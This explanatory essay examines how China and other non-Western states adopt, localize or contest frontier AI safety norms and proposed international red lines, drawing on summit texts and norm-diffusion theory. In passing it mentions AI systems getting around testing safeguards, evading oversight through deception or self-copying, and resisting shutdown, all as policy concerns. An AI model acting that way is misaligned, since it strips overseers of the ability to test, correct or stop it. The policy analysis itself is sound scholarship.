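# How China and other non-Western states adapt and contest AI safety norms

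## The norm in question: special limits on the most advanced AI

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how governments and companies should build, test and use artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. Most apply to AI in general, such as the expectation that it should respect privacy or treat people fairly. Since 2023 a narrower norm has spread, mainly from Britain, the United States and researchers connected to them. Under this norm, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, needs special limits because even its makers do not fully understand what it can do and because the worst accidents could affect every country. The strictest form of the norm is an international "red line", which is a use, behaviour or capability level of AI that every state must prohibit without exception. China, India and many other states outside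 the West have signed some of the texts that set out this norm, left others unsigned and written their own.

### Principle, standard, prohibition

In the study of international politics, a norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, here mostly states and AI developers. A norm differs from a habit in that people who break it expect blame, so they deny the act or make excuses for it. For example, a government accused of using chemical weapons almost always denies it, which is a sign that the norm against these weapons still holds. A norm need not be law, and many treaty clauses have little normative force.

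The norm about frontier AI exists at three levels of strictness, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The main principle, or general aim, is that AI should stay under human control. Almost any government can endorse it, partly because it leaves open what control means. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute, which selected statements that point towards cooperation. In DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech that Xi Jinping gave in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, but can refer to political control, cybersecurity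 or a preference for domestic technology. Two governments can therefore sign the same statement about control and mean different things by it.

A standard prescribes a practice, such as testing a model before release, publishing a safety plan, or reporting serious incidents. A company can follow a standard well or badly, and a government can adapt one to local conditions without abandoning it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Small changes of wording matter more in a prohibition than in a principle, because a narrowed prohibition may allow what it was meant to forbid. A prohibition also needs someone to check compliance, and the states that could gain most by breaking it must keep to it.

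### Bletchley and Seoul

The norm got its first broad endorsement on 1–2 November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), singles out models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from systems that do not follow human intent, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of such systems, including a duty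 to test them.

The declaration states a principle and outlines a standard, but it contains no threshold, ban, deadline or provision for inspectors. The governments twice acknowledged in it that policies may depend on "national circumstances". They also promised to help developing countries build AI capacity and to narrow the digital divide. A state that later insists on its own circumstances, or on putting development first, can therefore point to a text that Britain and the United States also endorsed.

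Six months later the focus shifted to companies. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), which sixteen companies signed. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted by the regulatory news service MLex, 2025). This comes close to a prohibition, except that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

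Zhipu, a start-up now called Z.ai, was the only mainland Chinese company among the sixteen. The organisers had approached others, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Singer doubts that lack of interest explains their absence. MLex reported that more Chinese companies appeared on the list when the British government updated it in February 2025, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, lists only four later signatories in all. METR also counted twelve companies that had published a safety policy, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

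In a ministerial statement at Seoul, governments agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gives examples of what the thresholds might cover: help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability to evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed the statement. China did not, as the law firm Freshfields noted at the time. China had signed the broad principle at Bletchley, but its absence from the Seoul list is thin evidence of a motive.

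In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that Singer found close to the Seoul commitments, in places word for word. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them in search of severe threats) and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. They added more on data and infrastructure security, and a line on open-source projects, where Chinese firms are strong. The Chinese text keeps most of Seoul's testing standard but lacks its focus on red lines that might stop a model and on what to do when one is reached. Singer speculates that red lines looked too restrictive to a government keen to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

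### The Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people had signed at the launch, and more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations have now done so. At the time of the launch, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that it would be hard to turn the words into action.

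The organisers endorse no particular red line. They leave the choice to scientists and diplomats and offer ten examples. Five of these, on autonomous weapons, children's safety and the like, cite no earlier agreement. The other five do:

| Possible red line | Earlier agreement that the organisers cite |
|---|---|
| AI making nuclear launch decisions | US and Chinese presidents, 2024 |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation, 2021, all 193 member states |
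| AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without explicit human permission | Statement by leading scientists, Beijing, 2024 |
| AI that people cannot shut down once they lose control of it | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018, by experts and civil-society groups |

The support listed in the right-hand column is uneven. Governments support the lines on how people use AI, and treaties on weapons they outlawed long ago. Only the last two rows are specific to frontier AI, and their support comes from scientists and civil society. Even the UNESCO entry is weaker than the number 193 suggests, because the recommendation is not binding and a government can endorse a ban on mass surveillance while maintaining that its own cameras are not mass surveillance.

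The organisers think agreement is feasible because rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, which makes red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They point to the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties, which states concluded during the Cold War, and to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which smaller states and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. The Mine Ban Treaty is a poor precedent for AI. Countries that join it clear their own mines even if the United States, Russia and China stay out, but a ban on self-copying AI without the United States and China would miss the two countries where such a system is most likely to appear.

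The list of signatories shows that support for these limits extends beyond the West. From China it includes the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, all at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. That institute also signed, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai. Other signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Peru, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister, and groups from India, Bangladesh, Nepal, Vietnam and the Gambia. No government signed, so the list is good evidence of what experts think but weak evidence of what states would accept.

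By early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments had reached no international agreement on red lines. The campaign's roadmap was always more modest than its headline demand. It foresaw a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers opening negotiations by the end of 2026, which is far short of an operational ban. The organisers ran six workshops in the first six months and report that the same six areas of risk came up every time, including loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. This is only mild evidence of a wider consensus, because the organisers convened the workshops themselves.

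The closest equivalent to the joint statement is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 21 September 2026. The leaders who issued it cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards, called for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission supported it. Three days later, the organisers of the red lines campaign put the number of heads of state and government above 27. In CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they welcomed the initiative and urged every government to open negotiations on thresholds "now", which implies that talks had not yet begun. They also asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning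 AI that builds better AI. Four days later, the statement's signatories included none of the Chinese people or institutions that had signed in 2025, although only 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it by then.

As many as 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Earlier that month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Secretary-General António Guterres made a milder request on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where he urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", a timeline that runs past the campaign's deadline. The AFP report in The Express Tribune,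 *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks. He demanded a legally binding instrument for autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

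In a similar move that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms in a Paris Call for AI Safety, which CeSIA criticized as too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The principle and the standard both gained support in 2026, but the prohibition has gained little.

### The Chinese bodies involved

Chinese policy on frontier AI comes from several bodies with different jobs.

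- The foreign ministry presents China's position abroad and published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces many of the binding rules for AI services.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts the technical standards that put such rules into practice.
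- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes and supervises the technology industry, and its think tank announced the company commitments of December 2024.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service, which also issues public warnings about threats from technology.
- CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions, founded in 2025, that acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

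Xue, Zeng and Yao, all members of CnAISDA's leadership, signed the red lines call, but neither CnAISDA nor any ministry did. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum that this gap between the signatories and the state may narrow, because China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share the signatories' concerns as Chinese models approach the frontier. Lu left open whether action would follow, and observed that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

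### A rough label

"Non-Western" states hardly form a group. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and developers from the United Arab Emirates signed commitments there. China has laboratories close to the frontier, so a limit on frontier models would restrict its own developers. The same limit would not restrict a country without such laboratories today, and that country's more pressing complaint is a lack of access to AI. Both concerns came up at the Barbados summit. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and also proposed shared regional pools of the processors that AI runs on. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. China claims to speak as a fellow developing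 country, a claim that Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, calls increasingly strained.

The West is no more united. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it. In the same debate, Emmanuel Macron called for stronger oversight and for every region to have its own computing power and models, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Macron's position was close to those of India and Brazil.

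International relations scholars expect states to adapt a norm to their existing beliefs or dispute it, and seldom to adopt it unchanged. This may do little harm to a principle, and a standard can remain useful despite a fair amount of it, but a red line is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere. It is unclear whether one red line can bind all states if each rewrites the norm to suit itself.

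## How theory explains the reshaping of norms

The first studies of how norms spread tended to focus on successful campaigns, such as those against landmines and chemical weapons, in which activists persuaded governments to adopt a universal principle. These studies made governments that resisted look merely backward. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya objected that the people receiving a foreign norm already have their own norms, many of them legitimate, and judge the new one against them. Acharya calls these existing beliefs and norms the "cognitive prior". Other scholars had noticed that a foreign norm spreads faster where it already matches domestic ones. Acharya found this explanation too static, because people can create a match where none existed.

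### Localization, step by step

Local actors can resist a foreign norm or let it replace their own. More often, Acharya argues, they localize it, reworking it to fit their beliefs and practices.

The idea comes from historians of Southeast Asia. Early rulers there sought out the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign and used it to raise the standing of kings, strengthening an institution they already had. But they kept the older local belief that a ruler has an inborn spiritual energy.

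Localization relies on grafting, which attaches the new norm to one that people already accept, and pruning, which removes the parts that do not fit. Soviet supporters of a purely defensive military posture, for example, used grafting when they presented it as a revival of a Soviet tradition so that it would not look like a Western import.

Acharya describes four stages:

1. Local actors resist, because they doubt the norm is useful or fear it will undermine what they have. They move on only if some of them come to think it could strengthen existing institutions. That requires institutions that are still legitimate but no longer quite adequate.
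2. Local advocates take the initiative and explain the norm's value to their own audience. They need to be credible, and nobody must take them for stooges of outsiders.
3. They adapt the norm by grafting and pruning. Local practice may shift too, but the new norm supplements the local order and does not overturn it.
4. New institutions grow out of the mixture, with the local influence still plain to see. Through them, local norms win recognition abroad, which Acharya calls amplification.

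Localization is more likely where local norms are strong, where people think of their society as unique, and where borrowing adds to the borrowers' authority. Displacement is more likely where insiders have already turned against the local norm. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded because reformers there were already trying to improve women's status. A 1930s campaign against female circumcision in Kenya failed because nationalists regarded the practice as part of their identity.

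### What ASEAN took and what it refused

Acharya tested the theory on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which responded very differently to two foreign norms in the 1990s.

The earlier one was "common security", a European idea from the Cold War that rivals gain more security from cooperating than from deterring each other. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asia-Pacific security organisation modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. ASEAN's members disliked this because they avoided military cooperation, had an official policy of keeping outside powers out of the region's affairs, and preferred informal talks to legal commitments. The proposals also all came from outsiders. "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia," Indonesia's former foreign minister Ali Alatas later told Acharya.

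A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then worked with Western scholars to turn the idea into "cooperative security", which the network put forward in 1991 as a local initiative. They kept the rejection of deterrence and the principle that every power should have a seat, but cut the legalistic measures and the European link between security and human rights. They could graft what remained onto ASEAN's refusal to become a military alliance and onto an Indonesian doctrine of "regional resilience". The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included the United States, Russia, Japan and China. The forum had no secretariat and no inspections, and compliance with its confidence-building measures was voluntary. Members found the phrase "conflict resolution" too intrusive and settled on "elaboration of approaches to conflicts".

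ASEAN gave up its policy of excluding outside powers, which several members already doubted. China had feared that its neighbours would use such a forum to jointly press it on territorial disputes. It came to accept the forum partly because the forum would not organise defence cooperation or give the United States a privileged role.

The norm that failed was related to humanitarian intervention but milder. In 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed "flexible engagement", under which ASEAN members could openly discuss each other's domestic affairs when these affected their neighbours. He had pruned any mention of coercion or sanctions, but the proposal still failed because it challenged non-interference, the norm at the top of ASEAN's hierarchy, which most members credited with keeping the peace. ASEAN also had no older norm to graft it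 onto, and the proposal's main champions, Pitsuwan and Malaysia's Anwar Ibrahim, were seen by their peers as agents of a Western agenda. ASEAN ended up with an informal process for monitoring members' economies and a ministerial "troika" for crises, which was instructed to stay out of internal affairs.

The comparison counts against some rival explanations. If American power had decided the matter, cooperative security should have failed, because Washington opposed it at first. If economic interdependence had decided it, flexible engagement should have succeeded, because a financial crisis was the ideal moment for it. Acharya has more trouble ruling out the explanation that illiberal governments, such as those of Vietnam and Burma, simply protected themselves. He replies that democratic Thailand and the Philippines also stayed with the consensus, and that protecting authoritarian governments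 was already part of what non-interference meant. But if a norm exists largely to keep governments in power, saying that a proposal clashed with their beliefs is almost the same as saying that it threatened their rule, and it is hard to use the theory to distinguish conviction from interest. The same problem arises whenever a government appeals to sovereignty.

The example is also discouraging for anyone who wants a red line, because ASEAN's members pruned binding obligations and intrusive verification, the parts a prohibition most needs.

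### Rules made in self-defence

Localization starts with a norm from outside, but *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (Acharya, 2011) describes a process that starts with a grievance. In what Acharya calls norm subsidiarity, local actors make their own rules to protect their autonomy from "dominance, neglect, violation, or abuse" by more powerful states. The main case is the 1955 Asia-Africa Conference at Bandung, where India's Jawaharlal Nehru and other leaders developed a norm against joining the great powers' Cold War alliances. Acharya finds similar behaviour in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

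A country can resent a powerful state's interference, but it can also resent neglect, when AI rules address powerful states' worries and ignore its own, such as its lack of computing power. A government can localize a safety norm at home while arguing abroad for a counter-norm about access.

### Contestation

While Acharya mostly studies what happens to a norm when it arrives, Antje Wiener (2017), in *A Theory of Contestation*, starts with the argument about it. She divides contestation, meaning practices that express disapproval of a norm, into two kinds. In reactive contestation, people reject a norm or refuse to carry it out. In proactive contestation, they engage with it critically, trying to clarify what it means or agree on how to carry it out. Wiener (2020) notes in *The Concept of Contestation of Norms* that proactive contestation is less frequent.

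Sometimes people disagree without knowing it, which Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, call interpretive contestation. In 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its rulers restricted foreign aid, France's foreign minister suggested that the UN Security Council authorise aid without the rulers' consent, citing the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine about atrocities such as genocide. Most other governments thought the doctrine did not apply to cyclones. This difference had been easy to miss until somebody tried to apply the doctrine, and differences over "human control" of AI may be just as easy to miss.

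Wiener also sorts norms by how general they are. In fisheries, sustainability is a fundamental norm, with wide moral reach and little detail. A quota or a minimum mesh size for nets is a standard, which is detailed enough for a fishing crew to follow. Organising principles, such as the rule of precaution, fall between the two. The best-known one in climate policy is "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has a duty to act but the duties differ. Wiener expects most contestation over fundamental norms, because a vague norm needs many further measures, each of which people can dispute.

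A red line is hard to place in this scheme because it should be as precise as a fishing quota and carry as much moral weight as a human right. Lisbeth Zimmermann, who studied how Guatemala took up foreign rule-of-law norms, found that the precision of a global norm determines how much leeway it leaves for local translation. A precise red line would therefore leave states little to localize after signing, so they would have more reason to contest the wording beforehand or refuse to sign.

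The boldest part of Wiener's theory is its account of legitimacy. She argues that everyone a norm affects should have regular access to the debate over it, because people from different backgrounds will always interpret norms differently. In her words, "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm". In practice, access is very unequal. Diplomats who negotiate a fisheries treaty can shape the text and, if they meet often enough, develop a common understanding of it, while a fisher can only follow the quota or break it. Wiener (2017), in *Agency of the governed in global international relations*, adds that people with more ways of taking part have a better chance of changing what the norm means.

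Wiener's claim is largely moral, and a government with full access may still cheat. But it does point to a weakness in the frontier AI norm, which is mainly British and American in origin. On Wiener's view, states that had no part in drafting the norm have a fair complaint even if its content is sound.

### Which disputes weaken a norm

Not every dispute damages a norm. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2018) examines how different types of contestation affect a norm's strength. Its key distinction is between validity contestation, in which people dispute whether a norm should hold at all, and applicatory contestation, in which they accept the norm but dispute whether or how it applies to a case.

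Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, use AIDS drugs to illustrate the difference between disputing a norm's validity and disputing its application. Some critics disputed the validity of international patent rules by arguing that they should not govern medicines at all. Most objectors argued only for broader exceptions in a health emergency. States such as Brazil pressed for such readings, and the international interpretation changed. The patent norm survived, but countries may now make or import generic versions in more circumstances. The International Criminal Court faced the more serious kind of dispute, over validity, when several African states that had first supported it began to question the court itself.

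*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) offers the fullest evidence. It compares four modern cases (the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the duty to prosecute international crimes and the moratorium on commercial whaling) with two historical ones, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of their core claims. They stayed robust when the dispute was about how to apply them (applicatory contestation), as long as it did not become permanent. In the modern cases, a sense that international institutions treated them unfairly pushed challengers towards attacking validity, while in the historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered.

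Six cases are too few to show whether fairness or power is the better explanation for AI, and the two suggest different remedies. Drafting the rules more inclusively could prevent many disputes if fairness matters most, but if power matters most, a challenge from China would be dangerous even with inclusive drafting.

A state that rejects a norm nearly always explains why, and its explanation gives the norm a definite meaning. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, argues that even outright rejection can make a norm more stable in this way. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can also rally a norm's defenders.

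Friendly disputes over how to apply a norm can leave it popular but undemanding, which is more worrying for a red line. The responsibility to protect began in 2001 as a proposal from an international commission, with criteria for military intervention when a state fails to protect its people. By the time the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote in 2005, governments had removed the criteria. Prantl and Nakano (2011), in *Global Norm Diffusion in East Asia*, describe a feedback loop in which regional and national objections changed the global norm itself, and they call the result "decidedly soft". Hardly anyone now disputes the norm's validity, so by that measure it is robust, but it obliges governments to do much less than the commission intended.

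### Where the theories fall short

The local actors in Acharya's theory were mostly weaker states that received norms from stronger ones. China is a permanent member of the Security Council, trains some of the world's most advanced models and writes norms for others to adopt. It can present itself as the weaker party in a dispute with the United States, but it can hardly do so with a smaller state such as Laos. Subsidiarity therefore explains some of China's rhetoric better than it explains China's position among states.

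Later work partly fills this gap. Acharya's *The R2P and norm diffusion* (2013) replaces the idea that norms travel in one direction with "norm circulation", in which critics send objections back to a norm's promoters. After the intervention in Libya, for example, critics called for stricter tests of last resort and proportionality. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) adds that local versions of norms often spread to other countries and into international bodies. *Alternate Norms*, a preprint, argues that contestation theory has neglected powers that build parallel norms and institutions to replace the existing ones. China's governance initiatives and the new organisation it has founded in Shanghai could be examples of either circulation or replacement, depending on how much of the original norm they keep.

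Critics also complain that these theories have a liberal bias. They argue that norm research leaves out the colonial history of liberal norms and treats their spread as if power played no part in it. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2014), Engelkamp, Glaab and Renner disagree with Deitelhoff and Zimmermann about what "local" and "Western" mean. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly object that, in most localization studies, local people may adjust a global norm at the margins, but its core stays the same.

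The charge has some force against Acharya, who defends local norms but also calls localization "progressive" and thinks it gives full displacement "a decent chance" in the long run. That makes adopting the foreign norm look like the expected end point. Wiener questions whether liberal norms deserve to be taken for granted, yet her test of legitimacy comes from democratic theory, in which the governed have a right to question the rules. A government that thinks only states should argue about international rules will reject that test. The concepts are still useful for describing what a state did to a norm, as long as the description doesn't assume that more adoption is better.

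The hardest practical problem is telling localization from lip service. A state may copy a group's language because it is unsure how to behave and copying seems safe, which Prantl and Nakano, following the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, call mimicking. Specialists disagree, for example, about whether Southeast Asian governments localized the responsibility to protect. David Capie argues that they never did. In his account, they took an "à la carte" approach, accepting the parts that suited them and ignoring or quietly resisting the rest, while outsiders did most of the promoting and rewording. Bellamy and Drummond argue that governments did localize the doctrine. They say governments removed its power to justify coercion, but the norm of non-interference also changed to allow expressions of concern, offers of help and some diplomatic pressure.

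Both sides agree that the foreign norm grew softer. They disagree about whether the local norm changed in return and whether insiders did the adapting. It is better to look for these changes and who made them than for sincerity, which nobody can observe.

### Four questions to ask of any text

The theories can be reduced to four questions about a state's version of a norm: what the state kept from the original, what it cut, what it added, and whether anyone is obliged to act.

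| Outcome | Kept | Cut | Added | Is anyone obliged to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The core and most of the detail | Little | Ways to carry it out | Yes, much as in the original |
| Localization | The core | Whatever clashes with strong local norms | Links to local beliefs and institutions | Yes, under the local version |
| Rhetorical adoption | The wording | The demands | Anything from nothing to a great deal | No |
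| Rejection | Nothing essential | The core | Sometimes a rival norm | Not under this norm |

A norm can create an obligation without being legally binding. Prantl and Nakano judge how hard a norm is by whether it legally binds its members, whether it is precise, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. The ASEAN Regional Forum would do badly on all three, yet its members created an institution, met every year and gave up an old policy. A norm creates an obligation if identifiable people have to do something they could otherwise have skipped, and others would notice if they did not. A legally binding treaty that bans only things no state wants to do creates no obligation in this sense.

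By this check, cooperative security was a case of localization, though a weak one. Flexible engagement was rejected, and the surveillance process and the troika were small concessions. The pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 is harder to classify. It includes most of Seoul's testing standard but not its thresholds for stopping a model. Whether it is localization or rhetoric depends on whether anyone holds the companies to it.

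The analysis also depends on what counts as a norm's core. The core of the frontier AI norm is that the most capable models need limits that other AI does not. A government may have strict AI rules on content, privacy or fraud and still have dropped that idea.

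## Sovereignty and development in China's global AI proposals

China has put its case on global AI governance in three main diplomatic texts. Xi Jinping announced the earliest in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General a few days later, and the UN catalogue lists the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) under information technology for sustainable development. The Initiative came out before the Bletchley Declaration, so its gaps show which parts of the frontier norm China left out of its own proposal, not what it deleted from the Declaration.

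The second text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), is a 13-point programme released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The third is Xi's speech at the same conference a year later, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

| | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi's speech, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
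| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability" | AI "always under human control" |
| Testing | Tests according to risk level | Risk tests, shared information, emergency response | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
| Who has a safety duty | Developers in general | Public bodies that use AI | Countries in general |
| Separate limits for frontier models | None | None | None |
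| Thresholds or banned capabilities | None | None | None |
| Sovereignty | Obey local laws, do not interfere | Respect sovereignty and "developmental differences" | Protect each country's culture |
| Access to AI | Equal rights to develop and use it | Infrastructure, data and training for developing countries | Training, cooperation centres, weather warnings |
| Trade restrictions | Oppose "unilateral coercive measures" | Remove "technology barriers" | Oppose "overstretching" national security |

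### Control without a frontier

The 2023 text comes closest to the frontier norm. In the fifth of its eleven clauses, China proposes a testing system based on risk levels and asks "R&D entities" to keep AI under human control. This places a vague duty on developers, with no test to pass and no penalty for failing. The duty applies to all developers, not just those building frontier models. Risk levels could in principle single out the most capable models, but the text does not specify what the levels measure.

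The Initiative also contains a few outright objections, which are the closest that any of the three texts comes to naming prohibitions. China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. It also opposes the theft of personal data and "exclusive groups" that hinder other countries' AI development. Most of these objections are about protecting states from other states, and none concerns what a model is able to do.

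The Action Plan is longer but less demanding. Only one of its thirteen points, the tenth, is about safety. China added some useful detail there, such as sharing information about threats, preparing emergency responses and making AI easier to interpret, but dropped the sentence about developers and human control. The provision closest to a specific safety duty is that public bodies should regularly assess the AI they use in services such as health care and transport. Elsewhere in the plan, China encourages "bold experimentation and exploration". It also dropped the 2023 objections and a clause that asked major countries to be prudent with military AI.

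In *A new paradigm*, an article for China Daily, Liu (2025), a researcher at Fudan University, welcomes the plan as a "fundamental shift" from governance centred on technology to governance centred on development. Liu also presents it as a response to a paradigm that the West dominates. On this view, the main danger is that poor countries will get too little AI, whereas the frontier norm starts from the danger that a few laboratories will build something they cannot control.

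By 2026 safety had moved up to the second of Xi's four "observations". Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group recalls in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it only out of duty. Xi restored the phrase about human control and mentioned the need to prevent loss of control, but he set no threshold and did not say who should test which models. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicts that the speech will lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release. China may therefore place fairly strict limits on its own developers without making any commitments to other governments.

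The core of the norm is treating frontier models as a separate class, and none of the three texts does this. China had accepted that class when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the omission by 2025. The texts keep the principle of human control and a loose version of the testing standard, but they contain no counterpart to the prohibition.

### Old principles in new clauses

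The ideas behind China's additions are much older than its interest in AI governance. In 1954 China and India agreed on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence: respect for each other's sovereignty and territory, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The governments at the Bandung Conference adopted similar principles the following year. The 2023 Initiative's clause on equal rights opens with "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit", nearly quoting the Five Principles. Its clause on sovereignty repeats the rule against interference and adds that companies must obey local law when they supply AI abroad.

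The equal-rights clause also covers every country regardless of its "social system", an old diplomatic term for whether a country is capitalist or socialist. Under the clause, a government's politics are not a valid reason to deny its country AI.

China's AI proposals also draw on Xi's more recent foreign policy. China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* reported that when Xi announced the Initiative, a foreign ministry spokesperson called it part of China's effort to advance the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative. Xi added a fourth programme, on global governance, in 2025. His four observations at the 2026 conference deal with development, security, civilizations and governance, in that order. China's diplomats hardly needed a new doctrine for AI, because they could fit it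 into each of the four existing programmes.

Xi's paragraph on security is the clearest example of combining shared safety concerns with China's position on sovereignty. He began with points familiar to delegates at Bletchley, saying that AI carries serious risks and that countries therefore need monitoring, early warning and emergency systems to keep it under human control. He then called on countries, "in the meantime", to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others".

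The second half comes from Chinese security diplomacy. In the 2023 Initiative, China had already called for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", and ASEAN had argued over two of those four adjectives in the early 1990s. "Overstretching" is a longstanding complaint, and Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, discuss it alongside the American restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. The two halves fit together more easily in Chinese than in English because one word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". A single paragraph can therefore present both a model that escapes control and an American export ban as threats to *anquan*.

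Xi's paragraph does not suggest that keeping AI safe might mean withholding it from someone. If a state crossed a red line, other countries might have to deny it chips or models, and that state could then quote the paragraph in its defence.

### An organisation in Shanghai

In 2023 China supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In the 2025 plan it still wanted the UN to be "the main channel". In 2026 Xi used weaker wording, asking countries only to "recognize the important role" of the UN. By then China had founded its own organisation.

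Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as part of a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be true. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

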